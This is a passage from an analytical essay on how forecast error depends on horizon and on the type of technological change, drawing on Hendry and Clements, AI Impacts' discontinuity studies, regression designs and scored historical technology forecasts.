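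Hendry and Clements assume instead that every model is wrong in many ways and that economies both evolve and suddenly shift. They divide forecast error into nine sources. Six involve either the model's fixed terms, such as averages and trends, or its responses to changing variables. A forecaster can misspecify or misestimate each of these two parts, and each can shift in reality. The other three sources are bad data, a change in the size of the random shocks, and the accumulation of errors over the horizon. The horizon-only hypothesis in effect covers only the last.

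Hendry and Clements conclude from theory, simulations and economic data that shifts in a model's fixed terms, such as its mean, cause the most forecast error. Ordinary shocks cause errors in both directions, which partly cancel out, whereas an unmodelled shift in the mean pushes every forecast off in the same direction. A change in how strongly one variable responds to another causes much less error if the variables stay near their usual averages. When a technology follows a steady trend, the slope is the mean of the yearly changes, so a change in slope is a shift in the mean.

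The error persists because many economic models assume a return to a long-run average. In a hypothetical country, unemployment has averaged 5 percent and closes 30 percent of any gap from its average each year. The average then rises to 8 percent without the forecaster knowing. The model predicts 5 percent for the next year, but unemployment rises to 5.9. Years later, when unemployment has settled at 8 percent, the model predicts a fall to 7.1. The forecast is 0.9 percentage points too low every year.

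Clements and Hendry (2010) give the general formula for this bias in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*. If α is the yearly rate of adjustment, here −0.3, and the mean shifts by Δ, every one-year forecast is off by −αΔ on average. New data do not reduce the error unless the forecaster also changes the model.

Their simplest remedy is to forecast that the next change will equal the last one. In the example, the first forecast after the shift becomes apparent is 0.27 points too high, the next is 0.19 points too high, and the error keeps shrinking by 30 percent a year. The latest change already includes the effect of the shift, even if the forecaster doesn't know what caused it. But it also includes the latest random shock, so random shocks contribute twice as much to the squared error of a one-year forecast.

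This remedy amounts to estimating the drift from a single yearly change. Setting m = 1 in the random-walk formula gives a squared error of 2K² at one year and 110K² at ten, compared with 30K² at ten years for a five-year average. The remedy suits economists who forecast the next quarter and can correct themselves soon afterwards. A technology forecaster who used it to look ten years ahead would risk large errors, because a single year's change is a noisy estimate of the drift.

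Clements and Hendry also describe a less drastic version that applies the same differencing to the fitted model. This removes the old average from the forecast but keeps the estimated relations between variables. Forecasters can also add the model's latest error to its next forecast, or average several models in the hope that a shift affects them differently. The random-walk rule for technology costs provides part of this protection because it starts from the latest cost.

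None of these remedies helps if the break comes after the forecast. Clements and Hendry acknowledge that the simple device does not really forecast but "closely tracks outcomes after the event." Frequent updating can therefore prevent a long run of similar errors, but it cannot prevent the error that a break in the third year causes in a twenty-year forecast.

Breaks can make a longer forecast more accurate than a shorter one. Suppose output normally grows by 0.02 a year in logarithms, and a crisis lowers its level once by 0.10. A forecaster who then averages the last five yearly changes gets zero and predicts no growth for the next year. A forecast made before the crisis would have correctly predicted growth of 0.02 for that year. Hendry and Clements note that this can happen with growth rates, though accumulated shocks may outweigh the effect.

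The best protection against breaks depends on the horizon. In a 1999 comparison that Hendry and Clements describe, simple extrapolation beat the Norwegian central bank's econometric model up to four quarters ahead, but the model did better at twelve quarters. The simple forecasts had smaller biases, but their random errors grew with the horizon until they outweighed that advantage.

### Saturation as a gradual slope change

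With saturation, the error from a slope change builds up over many years. Take again the new process spreading through factories, and let the ratio of users to non-users grow at a rate r. If the current share is p₀ and a forecaster extends the early growth rate indefinitely, the log error after τ years is

−ln(1 − p₀ + p₀e^(rτ))

If the share starts at 1 percent and its ratio to the remainder doubles every year, the exponential forecast is too high by 0.07 in natural log units after three years. The error rises to 0.27 after five years, 0.82 after seven and 2.42 after ten. After that it grows by about 0.69 a year, as it would if growth had stopped suddenly. Because the exponential forecast is close for several years before it fails, its early success is poor evidence that no ceiling exists.

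A forecaster who knows the ceiling avoids most of this error, and even a rough estimate helps with the timing. If the true ceiling is half the estimate, growth slows about one doubling time earlier than forecast, although the forecast final level is still twice the true level.

Physics limits how far some costs can fall. Farmer and Lafond note that coal plants typically convert about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity. Doubling that share would be a major improvement, but it would only halve the fuel needed. The cost of solar modules halves in about seven and a half years. Fuel makes up roughly 40 percent of the cost of coal power, and its price has no long-term downward trend, so a forecaster could tell in advance that total costs cannot keep falling indefinitely.

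The cost of building coal plants fell for decades, then began to rise around 1980. A ceiling can slow progress, but it does not explain why costs would rise, so a forecaster who had allowed for saturation would still have missed the reversal.

### How often trends break

The error that breaks add to a forecast depends on λ, and a single trend rarely has enough breaks to estimate λ. One way around this is to look at many trends. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to superconductors, to get a historical baseline for judging whether AI might advance abruptly.

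AI Impacts measures a discontinuity in years of progress at the old rate. In its example, a quantity that had been growing by two units a year rose from 600 to 800 in five years. At the old rate, that rise would have taken a hundred years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group recorded every discontinuity of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred large. It called a discontinuity robust if the researchers judged the earlier trend clear enough to make the departure unmistakable.

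*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more. Eighteen of the trends had none. Thirty-nine of the discontinuities were large, but only 14 of those were also robust. Ten events produced those 14: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the long-range Paris Gun, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile, and a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones.

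Gradual progress in one measure can cause a sudden break in another. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Aircraft had been improving for years, but they could not affect the transatlantic speed record until they could fly far enough to cross. Grace suggests that this range threshold turned years of gradual progress into a single jump. A forecaster who followed aircraft speed and range would have had more warning than one who followed only the transatlantic record.

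The count of years also depends on which trend the analyst extrapolates. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in warship size. An accelerating curve fits the warship data better, and the ship was 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. On many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The jump in size therefore did not lead to a permanently higher trend with the old growth rate, as a pure level jump would.

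In other cases, the jump came at the start of a change in the growth rate. The aircraft speed record had been rising by 16 miles per hour a year until 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, reached a speed 19 years ahead of the trend. Average growth afterwards was 129 miles per hour a year. The initial jump added about 300 miles per hour, and the faster growth would add more than that within three years. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years soon after it. Grace writes that a change in the growth rate is often more basic than the jump. The headline counts cover only jumps, so they give no direct estimate of how often growth rates change.

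Major inventions may not cause a jump in the trend. AI Impacts found no discontinuity equal to ten years of progress in US deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived, and none in a combined measure of telecommunications bandwidth and distance between 1840 and 2015. Discontinuities were much more common in measures of a single product feature, such as the height of a building (13 of 16), than in measures closer to a product's actual purpose (two of six, neither large). A feature can jump without the product serving its purpose better, as when someone builds an enormous ship that doesn't make shipping cheaper.

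### From rates to probabilities

AI Impacts calculated the rate of large robust discontinuities for each trend and then averaged the rates, which gave about 0.001 per trend per year. Pooling all the years of all the trends gives only about 0.0002, because a few records reach back thousands of years with little data. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities, so they regard their figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general.

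The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid that selection by taking 50 technologies from a general list of inventions. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities big and assumed that a closer look would confirm a third of those as large and robust, which is four technologies out of 50, or roughly 10 percent. The big discontinuities took an average of 88 years to arrive, counting from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. He converted this to a chance of about 1 percent a year for technologies that have a discontinuity at all. Multiplying the two percentages gives 0.1 percent a year, the same as the AI Impacts average.

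The agreement between the two estimates provides only limited support for either. Sempere relied mostly on encyclopedia articles and his own judgement, and his estimate depends directly on the assumption that a third of the cases would survive closer study. Both estimates also average over periods in which the rate may have differed greatly. Nine of the ten events on Grace's list fall between 1858 and 1987, so the modern rate could be well above the long-run average, although better records also make modern jumps easier to find.

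The table shows the chance of at least one break at each rate, assuming breaks occur independently. The rate for all discontinuities of ten years or more is a rough estimate, made by multiplying the AI Impacts average by 88/14. The last row uses the invented rate from the worked example.

| What the rate covers | Rate per year | Within 1 year | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
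| Large robust jumps, AI Impacts, all years pooled | 0.0002 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Large robust jumps, AI Impacts, average across trends | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| All jumps of ten years or more, scaled from AI Impacts | 0.006 | 0.6% | 6% | 17% |
| Big jumps, Sempere, technologies that have one | 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| Slope changes in the worked example | 0.05 | 5% | 40% | 79% |

Going by the AI Impacts average, a planner could nearly ignore large jumps even in a thirty-year forecast. But that average counts jumps by years of progress, and the log error from a given number of years depends on the drift. For milk production, with a drift of 0.02, a hundred-year jump is a factor of about seven, while for transistors, with a drift of 0.50, even a ten-year jump is a factor of about 150. The cost of a fast-moving technology could therefore double or halve overnight without being counted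 as a large jump. The slope change of 0.25 in the worked example would also go uncounted in its first year, when it equals only half a year of progress.

The low rate of large jumps therefore does not rule out frequent slope changes. The AI Impacts data also cannot provide independent evidence that breaks ruin forecasts, because the group defines a discontinuity as a departure from an extrapolated trend.

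Farmer and Lafond conclude from the measured forecast errors that forecasting still works despite breaks in the trend. The cost records include several clear breaks, so the errors already reflect their effect.

The way the errors grew supports their conclusion. With the values from the worked example and a five-year window, slope changes after the origin would raise the squared error 23 percent above the simple random-walk formula's prediction at five years and 145 percent above it at twenty, so the gap would have widened steadily with the horizon. Instead, the real errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted over most of the range, and at long horizons the two curves ran roughly parallel. Farmer and Lafond note that a changing drift can easily make squared errors grow faster than τ², but they saw no strong sign of this. They also simulated shocks with more extreme values than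 a normal distribution would produce, which raised the errors mainly at short horizons.

This is good evidence against slope changes of that size and frequency in a typical technology from their sample. It is weaker evidence against improvement stopping or reversing, because the sample leaves out cases such as nuclear electricity, whose log cost rose by about 0.13 a year. Too few records reach twenty years to show how often a rare slope change occurs.

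## How past forecasts can test horizon against type of change

A test of the three hypotheses has to sort past forecasts by type of change, but sorting them by outcome makes the test circular. If a trend counts as broken only when it departs from extrapolation, extrapolation will always do badly on broken trends. AI Impacts can define discontinuities this way because it is counting jumps, but the same definition can't be used to explain forecast error.

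### The circularity problem

Sorting forecasts by outcome exaggerates the effect of type and hides the effect of the horizon. Suppose a quantity follows a steady trend that never breaks, with normally distributed shocks and a volatility of 0.24. The forecaster knows its drift exactly. An analyst who doesn't know that the trend never breaks calls it "broken" whenever a forecast is wrong by a factor of two or more, and "steady" otherwise. The table gives the average size of the log error the analyst would find.

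| Horizon | Share called broken | Error, "steady" | Error, "broken" | Error, all forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20% | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| 10 years | 36% | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.61 |
| 20 years | 52% | 0.33 | 1.34 | 0.86 |

The data contain only one type of change, and the average error doubles between five and twenty years. The error in the "steady" column stays flat because the analyst has moved every forecast with a large error out of it. The analyst would wrongly conclude that steady trends are about as predictable twenty years ahead as five and that breaks cause the large errors, which is close to the type-only hypothesis.

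### Choosing labels at the origin

To avoid this, an analyst has to label each forecast using only data and documents that existed when the forecast was made, preferably before looking up the outcome. The length of the prior record is the easiest label to check, by counting the years of data. But a short record makes a forecast worse even without a break, because it gives a poor estimate of the drift. The analyst therefore has to compare forecasts whose records are similar in length, or include record length as a separate variable.

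A stricter version would require the trend to be statistically significant at the forecast origin. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies whose improvement was significant at the 10 percent level, but they tested the full record. Testing at the origin would exclude some good trends at first. For solar modules, five typical yearly price changes, with an average fall of 0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, give a t-statistic of 1.49, below the 1.53 required. All 33 changes give 3.8. Early forecasts of solar prices might therefore not count as forecasts of a steady trend, which is fair because nobody could yet have been confident that the trend was steady.

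A study could also label forecasts by whether they depend on a method that does not yet exist. This label comes closest to what people mean by a paradigm shift, but applying it takes judgement. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) includes HMS *Warrior*, an 1860 ship that was one of the first two warships with an armoured iron hull and was over 40 percent larger than any earlier ship in the series. Reasonable judges could disagree about whether an 1855 forecast of a warship that size depended on a new method. The largest ship in the world at the time, the liner *Persia*, already had an iron hull, but nobody had built an armoured iron warship. The study therefore needs several judges who see only documents from the time, and it should report how often they agree.

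It is similarly hard to label past forecasts by how close a trend was to a known physical limit. Wooden warships were close to their size limit by the late 1850s. The frigates HMS *Mersey* and HMS *Orlando* were about 335 feet long, and the strain on their hulls opened the seams. But the *Orlando* showed signs of structural failure only after a voyage in 1863, three years after the launch of the iron-hulled *Warrior*, so nobody labelling an 1858 forecast could use that evidence. Forecasters who knew the limits of wood might also have got the direction of the change wrong, expecting warships to stop growing when iron let them grow faster.

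Judges would rarely disagree about whether a forecast concerns a measured quantity or a first-time event. Comparing the errors is harder because a first-time event has a date but no value, so the analyst has to use timing error for both groups. Many first-time events also depend on a quantity that people were already measuring. For example, the first non-stop transatlantic flight was not possible until aircraft had enough range.

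Existing forecast categories can mix type of change with horizon. The National Research Council committee's short-term forecasts cover up to five years and start from "a reasonably clear picture of available technologies", while its long-term forecasts are subject to unforeseen advances. If short-term forecasts in this sense are more accurate, the reason could be either the shorter horizon or the better-understood technology.

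A workable rule might be to label a quantity steady if at least ten years of data exist when the forecast is made and the forecast doesn't depend on a method that has yet to be demonstrated, and to label everything else break-prone. This rule is crude, and some trends labelled steady will break. That is acceptable because the test is whether the labels predict forecast error, and it could show that they don't.

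### How the measure and the curve affect the label

Even when analysts label the type of change in good faith, the label depends on which quantity they track. AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight, but found no clear progress in cost-effectiveness. The Washington Monument was more than a hundred years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built, but it was not a notable jump among structures still standing at the time, because earlier record holders had lost height or collapsed.

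The shape of the curve matters as much. In the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876, AI Impacts found eleven jumps of more than ten years when it extrapolated a linear trend up to 1804 and an exponential one afterwards. The *Warrior* was the largest, at 77 years. The group then tried a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates until it becomes infinite at a fixed date:

tonnage = 1 / (c × year + d)^(1/3)

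With suitable constants c and d, this curve fits well, and not one of the jumps exceeds ten years.

Part of this result follows from the shape of the hyperbola. It becomes infinite in about 1869, so it implies that ships of any size will exist by then, and no ship from 1860 can be more than about nine years ahead of it. But this limit does not explain the result for HMS *Queen*, from 1839, which could have been up to about thirty years ahead of the hyperbola. It was less than ten years ahead of the hyperbola and 41 years ahead of the exponential trend.

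A hindcast starting in 1804 draws each curve through just two ships, the *Royal Sovereign* of 1701 (1,883 tons) and the *Hibernia* of 1804 (2,530 tons).

| Year | Actual record | Exponential forecast | Hyperbolic forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1839 | 3,104 | 2,797 | 3,155 |
| 1860 | 6,039 | 2,971 | 4,160 |

The exponential forecast for 1860 is too low by a factor of two, and the hyperbolic one by a factor of 1.45. The hyperbolic forecast is closer, but a forecaster in 1804 had little reason to choose a hyperbola, and it would have implied infinitely large ships by 1876. AI Impacts chose its formula after seeing how well it fitted the whole series. Using the best-fitting curve to judge whether a trend broke therefore reintroduces hindsight.

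In other records, the number and size of jumps also depend on the model fitted to the data. Land speed records contain no jump of more than ten years when fitted with a single straight line, but four when fitted with several. The forecaster Nuño Sempere's study *Discontinuous Progress* used linear extrapolation and found about four jumps in the speed of travel around the world, though the data look more like a hyperbola or an exponential. A 1931 flight around the world was 11 or 40.5 years ahead of the trend, depending on the model.

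A change in the test used to measure progress can also look like a break in the trend. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared two versions of a test by METR, an organisation that estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Across seven systems, each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. If an analyst switched versions without adjusting for this, a steady trend would appear to speed up by about a fifth. The figure is uncertain because it rests on only seven systems (the 95 percent interval is 1.02 to 1.39), but a difference of this size could be mistaken for a modest change in slope.

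It is safest to choose the measure and the curve before looking at later data. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* provides much of the rule needed to do this. The researchers normally assume linear or exponential growth, reassess the trend at each data point, and start a new, faster trend only at the third point, after two surprises in a row. But they also judge for themselves how well a curve fits, and they could see the later data. A computer program that applied fixed criteria to only the earlier points would prevent the later data from influencing the choice of curve.

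### A regression that separates the hypotheses

Once each forecast has a label, the analyst can fit a line for each type:

ln|log error| = a + b × ln(horizon) + residual

The intercept a gives the typical one-year error, because ln(horizon) is zero at one year. The slope b shows how fast error grows with the horizon. If b is 0.5, error doubles when the horizon quadruples, and if b is 1, error grows in proportion to the horizon. Dividing each error by the volatility estimated when the forecast was made keeps noisy but unbroken trends from being mistaken for break-prone ones.

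| Hypothesis | Typical one-year error | Regression slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon-only | Same for both types | Same for both types, above zero |
| Type-only | Larger for break-prone quantities | Zero for both types |
| Interaction | Same or larger for break-prone quantities | Above zero; steeper for break-prone quantities, or equal if their one-year error is larger |

Parallel lines count as interaction because the vertical axis is logarithmic. In the invented figures used earlier to illustrate the interaction hypothesis, both regression slopes are 1, although the gap between the errors widens. If the effects of type and horizon were additive, the gap would stay constant and the lines would converge. For example, if error rises from 0.1 to 0.4 between one year and ten for one type of change, and from 0.5 to 0.8 for the other, the regression slopes are 0.6 and 0.2.

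The error formulas for steady trends and breaks also imply particular regression slopes. If the expected squared error grows as τ^p, where τ is the horizon, the typical error grows as τ^(p/2), so the slope is p/2.

| Main source of error | Growth of squared error | Regression slope |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks around a well-estimated trend | τ | 0.5 |
| Drift misestimated from a short record | τ² | 1 |
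| Level jump just after the origin | None | 0 |
| Slope change just after the origin | τ² | 1 |
| Level jumps at random times | τ | 0.5 |
| Slope changes at random times | τ³ | 1.5 |

For a steady trend, shocks and drift error combine, and the regression slope at horizon τ is

b = ½ × (m + 2τ) / (m + τ)

where m is the number of yearly changes in the record. This starts near 0.5, reaches 0.75 when the horizon equals the length of the record, and approaches 1 beyond that. With five yearly changes it is already 0.9 at twenty years. A regression slope near 1 could therefore mean either that the trend's own slope changed or that forecasters had little data, which is why the analyst needs to know the record length.

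A regression slope of 1.5 is an upper limit that real data may not reach. In the earlier example, where a quantity is as volatile as transistor costs and its trend changes slope every twenty years on average, the regression slope is about 0.6 between horizons of one and five years and about 1.3 between ten and twenty. Random level jumps give the same regression slope as ordinary shocks, so they can raise the whole line without making it steeper.

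These figures describe the root-mean-square error. A regression on individual log errors gives more weight to the typical forecast, which is unaffected by breaks when they are rare. It could therefore show a slope near 0.5 for break-prone quantities even if a few very large errors dominate the average. A second regression, on the logarithm of the mean squared error at each horizon, is worth running, with its slope halved to match the root-mean-square figures.

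### Matched designs

In an ordinary collection of old forecasts, the long-range ones may come from different people, periods and subjects than the short-range ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing forecasts of different quantities that the same people made for the same date. If a panel in 2000 forecasts the price of copper wire and the performance of an experimental battery in 2010, the horizon and the panel's general skill are the same for both. If forecasts for experimental technologies had larger errors across many such pairs, that would be evidence against the view that accuracy depends only on the horizon.

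With a single target date, the analyst cannot tell whether the gap in error between types of change widens with the horizon. The panel has to forecast the same quantities for at least two dates so that the analyst can compare the growth in error. With this design, the analyst also cannot rule out that the panel knew more about copper than about batteries.

The alternative is to follow forecasts of one target as its date approaches, so the quantity and the outcome stay the same while the horizon shrinks. On a steady trend, the error tends to shrink gradually. If the slope changes unexpectedly, the error tends to stay the same until the change and shrink only afterwards. For example, if a trend speeds up by 0.10 a year in 2014 and the target date is 2020, every forecast from before 2014 is off by 0.6, leaving aside noise. Even a forecast from 2013 misses all six years of faster growth. A forecaster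 who extrapolates the average of the last five yearly changes is off by 0.24 in 2016 and 0.04 in 2018.

The errors thus form a plateau that ends at the break. A regression of error on horizon, using only the forecasts from before 2014, would give a slope near zero. That slope would reflect the fixed dates of the break and the target, so it would not show that accuracy depends only on the type of change. Testing that requires many targets, with breaks at different distances from the target date. The design is still a good way to tell what went wrong with a forecast, because accumulated noise does not produce such a plateau.

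### Eight forecasts from start to finish

In an invented example, a panel in 2000 forecasts the 2002 and 2008 values of four quantities, each set to 100 in 2000. The analyst labels the costs of electric motors and window glass steady because each has twenty years of data and needs no new method. The analyst labels the brightness of a new type of lamp and the capacity of a new type of battery break-prone because they depend on methods that no one has demonstrated.

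| Quantity | Horizon | Forecast | Actual | Log error | Log of its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motors (steady) | 2 years | 90 | 99 | 0.10 | −2.35 |
| Motors (steady) | 8 years | 60 | 54 | −0.11 | −2.25 |
| Glass (steady) | 2 years | 80 | 76 | −0.05 | −2.97 |
| Glass (steady) | 8 years | 40 | 48 | 0.18 | −1.70 |
| Lamps (break-prone) | 2 years | 120 | 150 | 0.22 | −1.50 |
| Lamps (break-prone) | 8 years | 200 | 400 | 0.69 | −0.37 |
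| Batteries (break-prone) | 2 years | 110 | 99 | −0.11 | −2.25 |
| Batteries (break-prone) | 8 years | 400 | 100 | −1.39 | 0.33 |

Because there are only two horizons, each regression line passes through the average of the last column at each horizon. For the steady quantities, that average rises from −2.66 at two years to −1.98 at eight. The logarithm of the horizon rises by ln 4, or 1.39, so the slope is 0.68/1.39 = 0.49. For the break-prone quantities, the average rises from −1.88 to −0.02, which gives a slope of 1.34.

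Extending the lines back to one year gives similar typical errors for the two types, 0.05 for steady trends and 0.06 for break-prone quantities. By eight years the typical errors are 0.14 and 0.98. The horizon-only hypothesis fails because the lines differ, and the type-only hypothesis fails because neither slope is zero. The slopes are close to 0.5 for steady trends and somewhat below 1.5 for break-prone quantities, as the interaction hypothesis predicts.

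Eight forecasts are too few to establish this. Even if they were independent, the 95 percent interval for the 0.84 difference in slopes would run from about −0.5 to 2.2, which includes zero. They are not independent, because the two forecasts for each quantity share the first two years of shocks. Calculating one slope per quantity gives 0.07 for motors, 0.91 for glass, 0.82 for lamps and 1.86 for batteries. Glass, a steady quantity, has a steeper slope than lamps. Using these four slopes instead of the eight forecasts widens the interval to about −2.0 to 3.7.

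### Vague and famous forecasts

Some real forecasts are worded too vaguely to have a numerical error. For example, no log error can be calculated for "Batteries will be much better by 2030". If the analyst drops such statements, the sample shifts towards quantities that people were already measuring, which are more likely to be steady. If the analyst keeps them and scores them generously, vague long-range forecasts will look accurate. Long-range forecasts will also look more accurate if people ask easier questions at long range. Writing down what would count as success before looking up the outcome helps, but missing data and ambiguous wording still make some old forecasts impossible to score.

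Famous forecasts are a poor sample because people often remember them for being strikingly right or wrong, which selects by outcome just as a circular label does. In the earlier example of a steady trend with a volatility of 0.24, if people remembered only forecasts that were wrong by a factor of two or more, the average error among those would rise from 0.76 at one year to 1.11 at ten. Among all forecasts, it would more than triple, from 0.19 to 0.61. A collection of famous failures would therefore understate the effect of the horizon. Scoring every forecast in a given report or survey is safer.

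### When thousands of forecasts contain few independent cases

Hindcasts avoid both problems because a fixed rule makes every possible forecast, but the forecasts overlap. If the drift is known, two twenty-year forecasts with origins one year apart share nineteen of their twenty yearly shocks, so their errors have a correlation of 0.95. The errors of two forecasts of the same target, made nine and ten years ahead, also have a correlation of 0.95. Treating such forecasts as independent makes the regression look far more precise than it is.

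Long records make this worse. When the drift is estimated from five yearly changes, a record of T years allows (T − 6)(T − 5)/2 forecasts. A 13-year record allows 28, while Farmer and Lafond's 79-year milk record allows 2,701. They limit forecasts to twenty years ahead, but milk still accounts for about 1,270 of their 6,391 forecasts. Fifty-four of the milk forecasts are for exactly twenty years ahead, though the record has room for only three non-overlapping forecast periods of that length.

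Farmer and Lafond use simulation to deal with the overlap. They generate artificial cost histories with the same lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real ones, run the same hindcasts on them, and repeat this many times to see how much the results vary by chance. Lafond and colleagues use the same approach for experience curves and note that having many short series limits the problem. An analyst comparing types of change could simulate data without breaks, apply the same labels and regression, and count how often a difference in slopes as large as the real one appears.

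A simulation that generates each technology's data separately leaves out events that affect several technologies at once. Farmer and Lafond classify 39 of their 53 technologies as chemicals, and much of the chemical data stops abruptly because it comes from a book published in 1972. If those records had continued, the 1973 oil shock would have affected many of them together, and an analyst might have counted that one shock as dozens of separate breaks in trend.

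A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n series have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information about the average error as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent series. Forty series with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about eight independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth two. Adding more series from the same industry then helps very little.

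The available data points often share an event or a source. The 88 discontinuities that AI Impacts counted came from 63 events, since one invention or structure can set records on several measures. In Costa's audit of evidence on AI progress, METR's test programme supplied 52 of 71 quantitative results. Costa calculates from each source's share that the collection is equivalent to 1.85 equally represented sources. Any fault in METR's test could bias most of the results in the same direction.

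For break-prone quantities, the effective sample size is therefore closer to the number of separate breaks than to the number of forecasts. A study should report the number of breaks and repeat the regression with each break left out in turn. If the difference between the types disappears without the oil shock, the study has measured only the effect of that shock.

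## Technology forecasts scored after the fact

Researchers have scored several large sets of old technology forecasts. Albright's review of Kahn and Wiener and a later study of military technology each cover forecasts for a single target year, so they show how much accuracy varies between technologies at roughly the same horizon. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, and later Mullins, compared accuracy at different horizons. Reported success rates range from 14 to 76 percent, but much of the difference comes from the scoring rules.

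### Different fields at the same horizon

Kahn and Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the twentieth century. Albright asked eight experts to judge each one independently. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, the experts used a five-point scale: 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good prediction that had come true, 3 for something that might still happen, 4 for a wrong forecast, and 5 if the expert couldn't see what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

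About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. Albright then sorted the forecasts into nine fields, including defence, materials and aerospace. About 80 percent of those on computers and communication passed, while no other field had a pass rate above about 50 percent.

All 100 forecasts were made at the same time and had the same deadline 33 years later, so the horizon cannot explain the gap between fields. This counts against the horizon-only hypothesis. However, Kahn and Wiener expected most of the innovations well before 2000. If they expected the computing innovations sooner than the others, those innovations could be delayed longer and still meet the deadline.

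Albright attributes the field's success to gains in capability and cost that were already visible in 1967, which leaves open why those trends lasted for decades. But he proposed this explanation after seeing the gap in accuracy, and one successful field cannot show that the trends caused the success. The samples are also small, with 100 forecasts spread across nine fields, or about eleven each. Nine correct out of eleven would have a 95 percent confidence interval of 48 to 98 percent.

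Another possible explanation is that the best-rated forecasts mostly required known inventions to improve and spread. The top four were cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and multiple applications for lasers and masers (the microwave equivalent of lasers). Businesses already used computers in 1967, and lasers and communications satellites already existed. Two of the four worst-rated forecasts were about human hibernation, which nobody had achieved. But a forecast could also rate poorly when the technology already existed. Another of the worst four was the use of nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and power, and the United States had already tested them for excavation.

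The panel's ratings are a rough measure. Panellists differed greatly in how many of the innovations they thought had happened, and they agreed least about ambiguous forecasts, such as one about new techniques for keeping fit. Averaging the ratings can also hide disagreement. If four panellists rate a forecast 1 and the other four say it has not happened yet, the average is 2 and the forecast counts as accurate.

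Kahn and Wiener gave no sign that they expected their forecasts to be more accurate in some fields than in others. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected that share to come true. He notes that they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations at odds of up to five to one in favour, so they must have given those on the main list a probability above 83 percent. If they had given every forecast a probability of 92.5 percent, their Brier score would have been about 0.18 in a field where 80 percent came true and about 0.52 in one where 40 percent did. Giving every forecast a probability of 50 percent would have scored 0.25 in either field.

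Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar gap. They took 81 forecasts about ground warfare technology, nearly all for 2020, from five 1990s sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank book and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four rating each one. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, someone in any technologically developed country had demonstrated a fully tested system, offered one for sale or put one into use, even experimentally.

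The average score was 0.76. The 38 statements about information technologies, such as sensors, command systems and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87. The 43 about physical technologies, such as weapons, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. The difference is statistically significant whether half-true statements count as successes (P = 0.004) or as failures (P = 0.035). Those tests treat the statements as independent, but several concern the same development, such as military drones.

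Kott and Perconti also made choices that affect the scores. They left out vague statements and removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available". When assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view and gave extra weight to the assessors who knew the field best. They didn't count technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them, which they regard as a more serious limitation.

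The lowest-scoring category, weapons aimed at visible targets, contains two pairs of contradictory forecasts, so at least two of its forecasts had to be wrong. In one pair, one source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another expected none on any air or ground platform. Removing both pairs would raise the average for physical technologies to at most about 0.7, so the gap would remain.

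Kott and Perconti call the reasons for the gap "far from obvious" but suspect that it reflects differences in the nature and maturity of the technologies. Neither they nor Albright labelled each technology by its trend when the forecast was made. The long fall in the cost of computing may also explain much of both results, in which case the two studies are closer to one independent piece of evidence than two.

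### The effect of the horizon

Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the forecasting method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and forecasts with short horizons were more accurate than those with long ones. The other seven attributes were the technology's area, maturity and complexity, the type of prediction, the type of publication, the region where the forecast originated and the region it was about. The sample had 310 verified forecasts, according to New Space Economy, a trade publication.

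Kott and Perconti report that 38 to 39 percent of these forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, but only 14 percent at eleven years or more. They used the same rule as Mullins, which tolerates a timing error of up to 30 percent of the horizon. Fye and colleagues excluded the few forecasts beyond twenty years as outliers.

Accuracy falls more steeply with horizon than the percentages show, because the rule is stricter for short forecasts. It allows about four months on either side for a one-year forecast and four and a half years for a 15-year forecast. The State of AI Report, which grades its own one-year forecasts on its *Predictions* page, has an example of how a short window affects a grade. In 2023 it predicted that a group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. It marked the prediction as a miss a year later, although it says later events have made that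 grade out of date.

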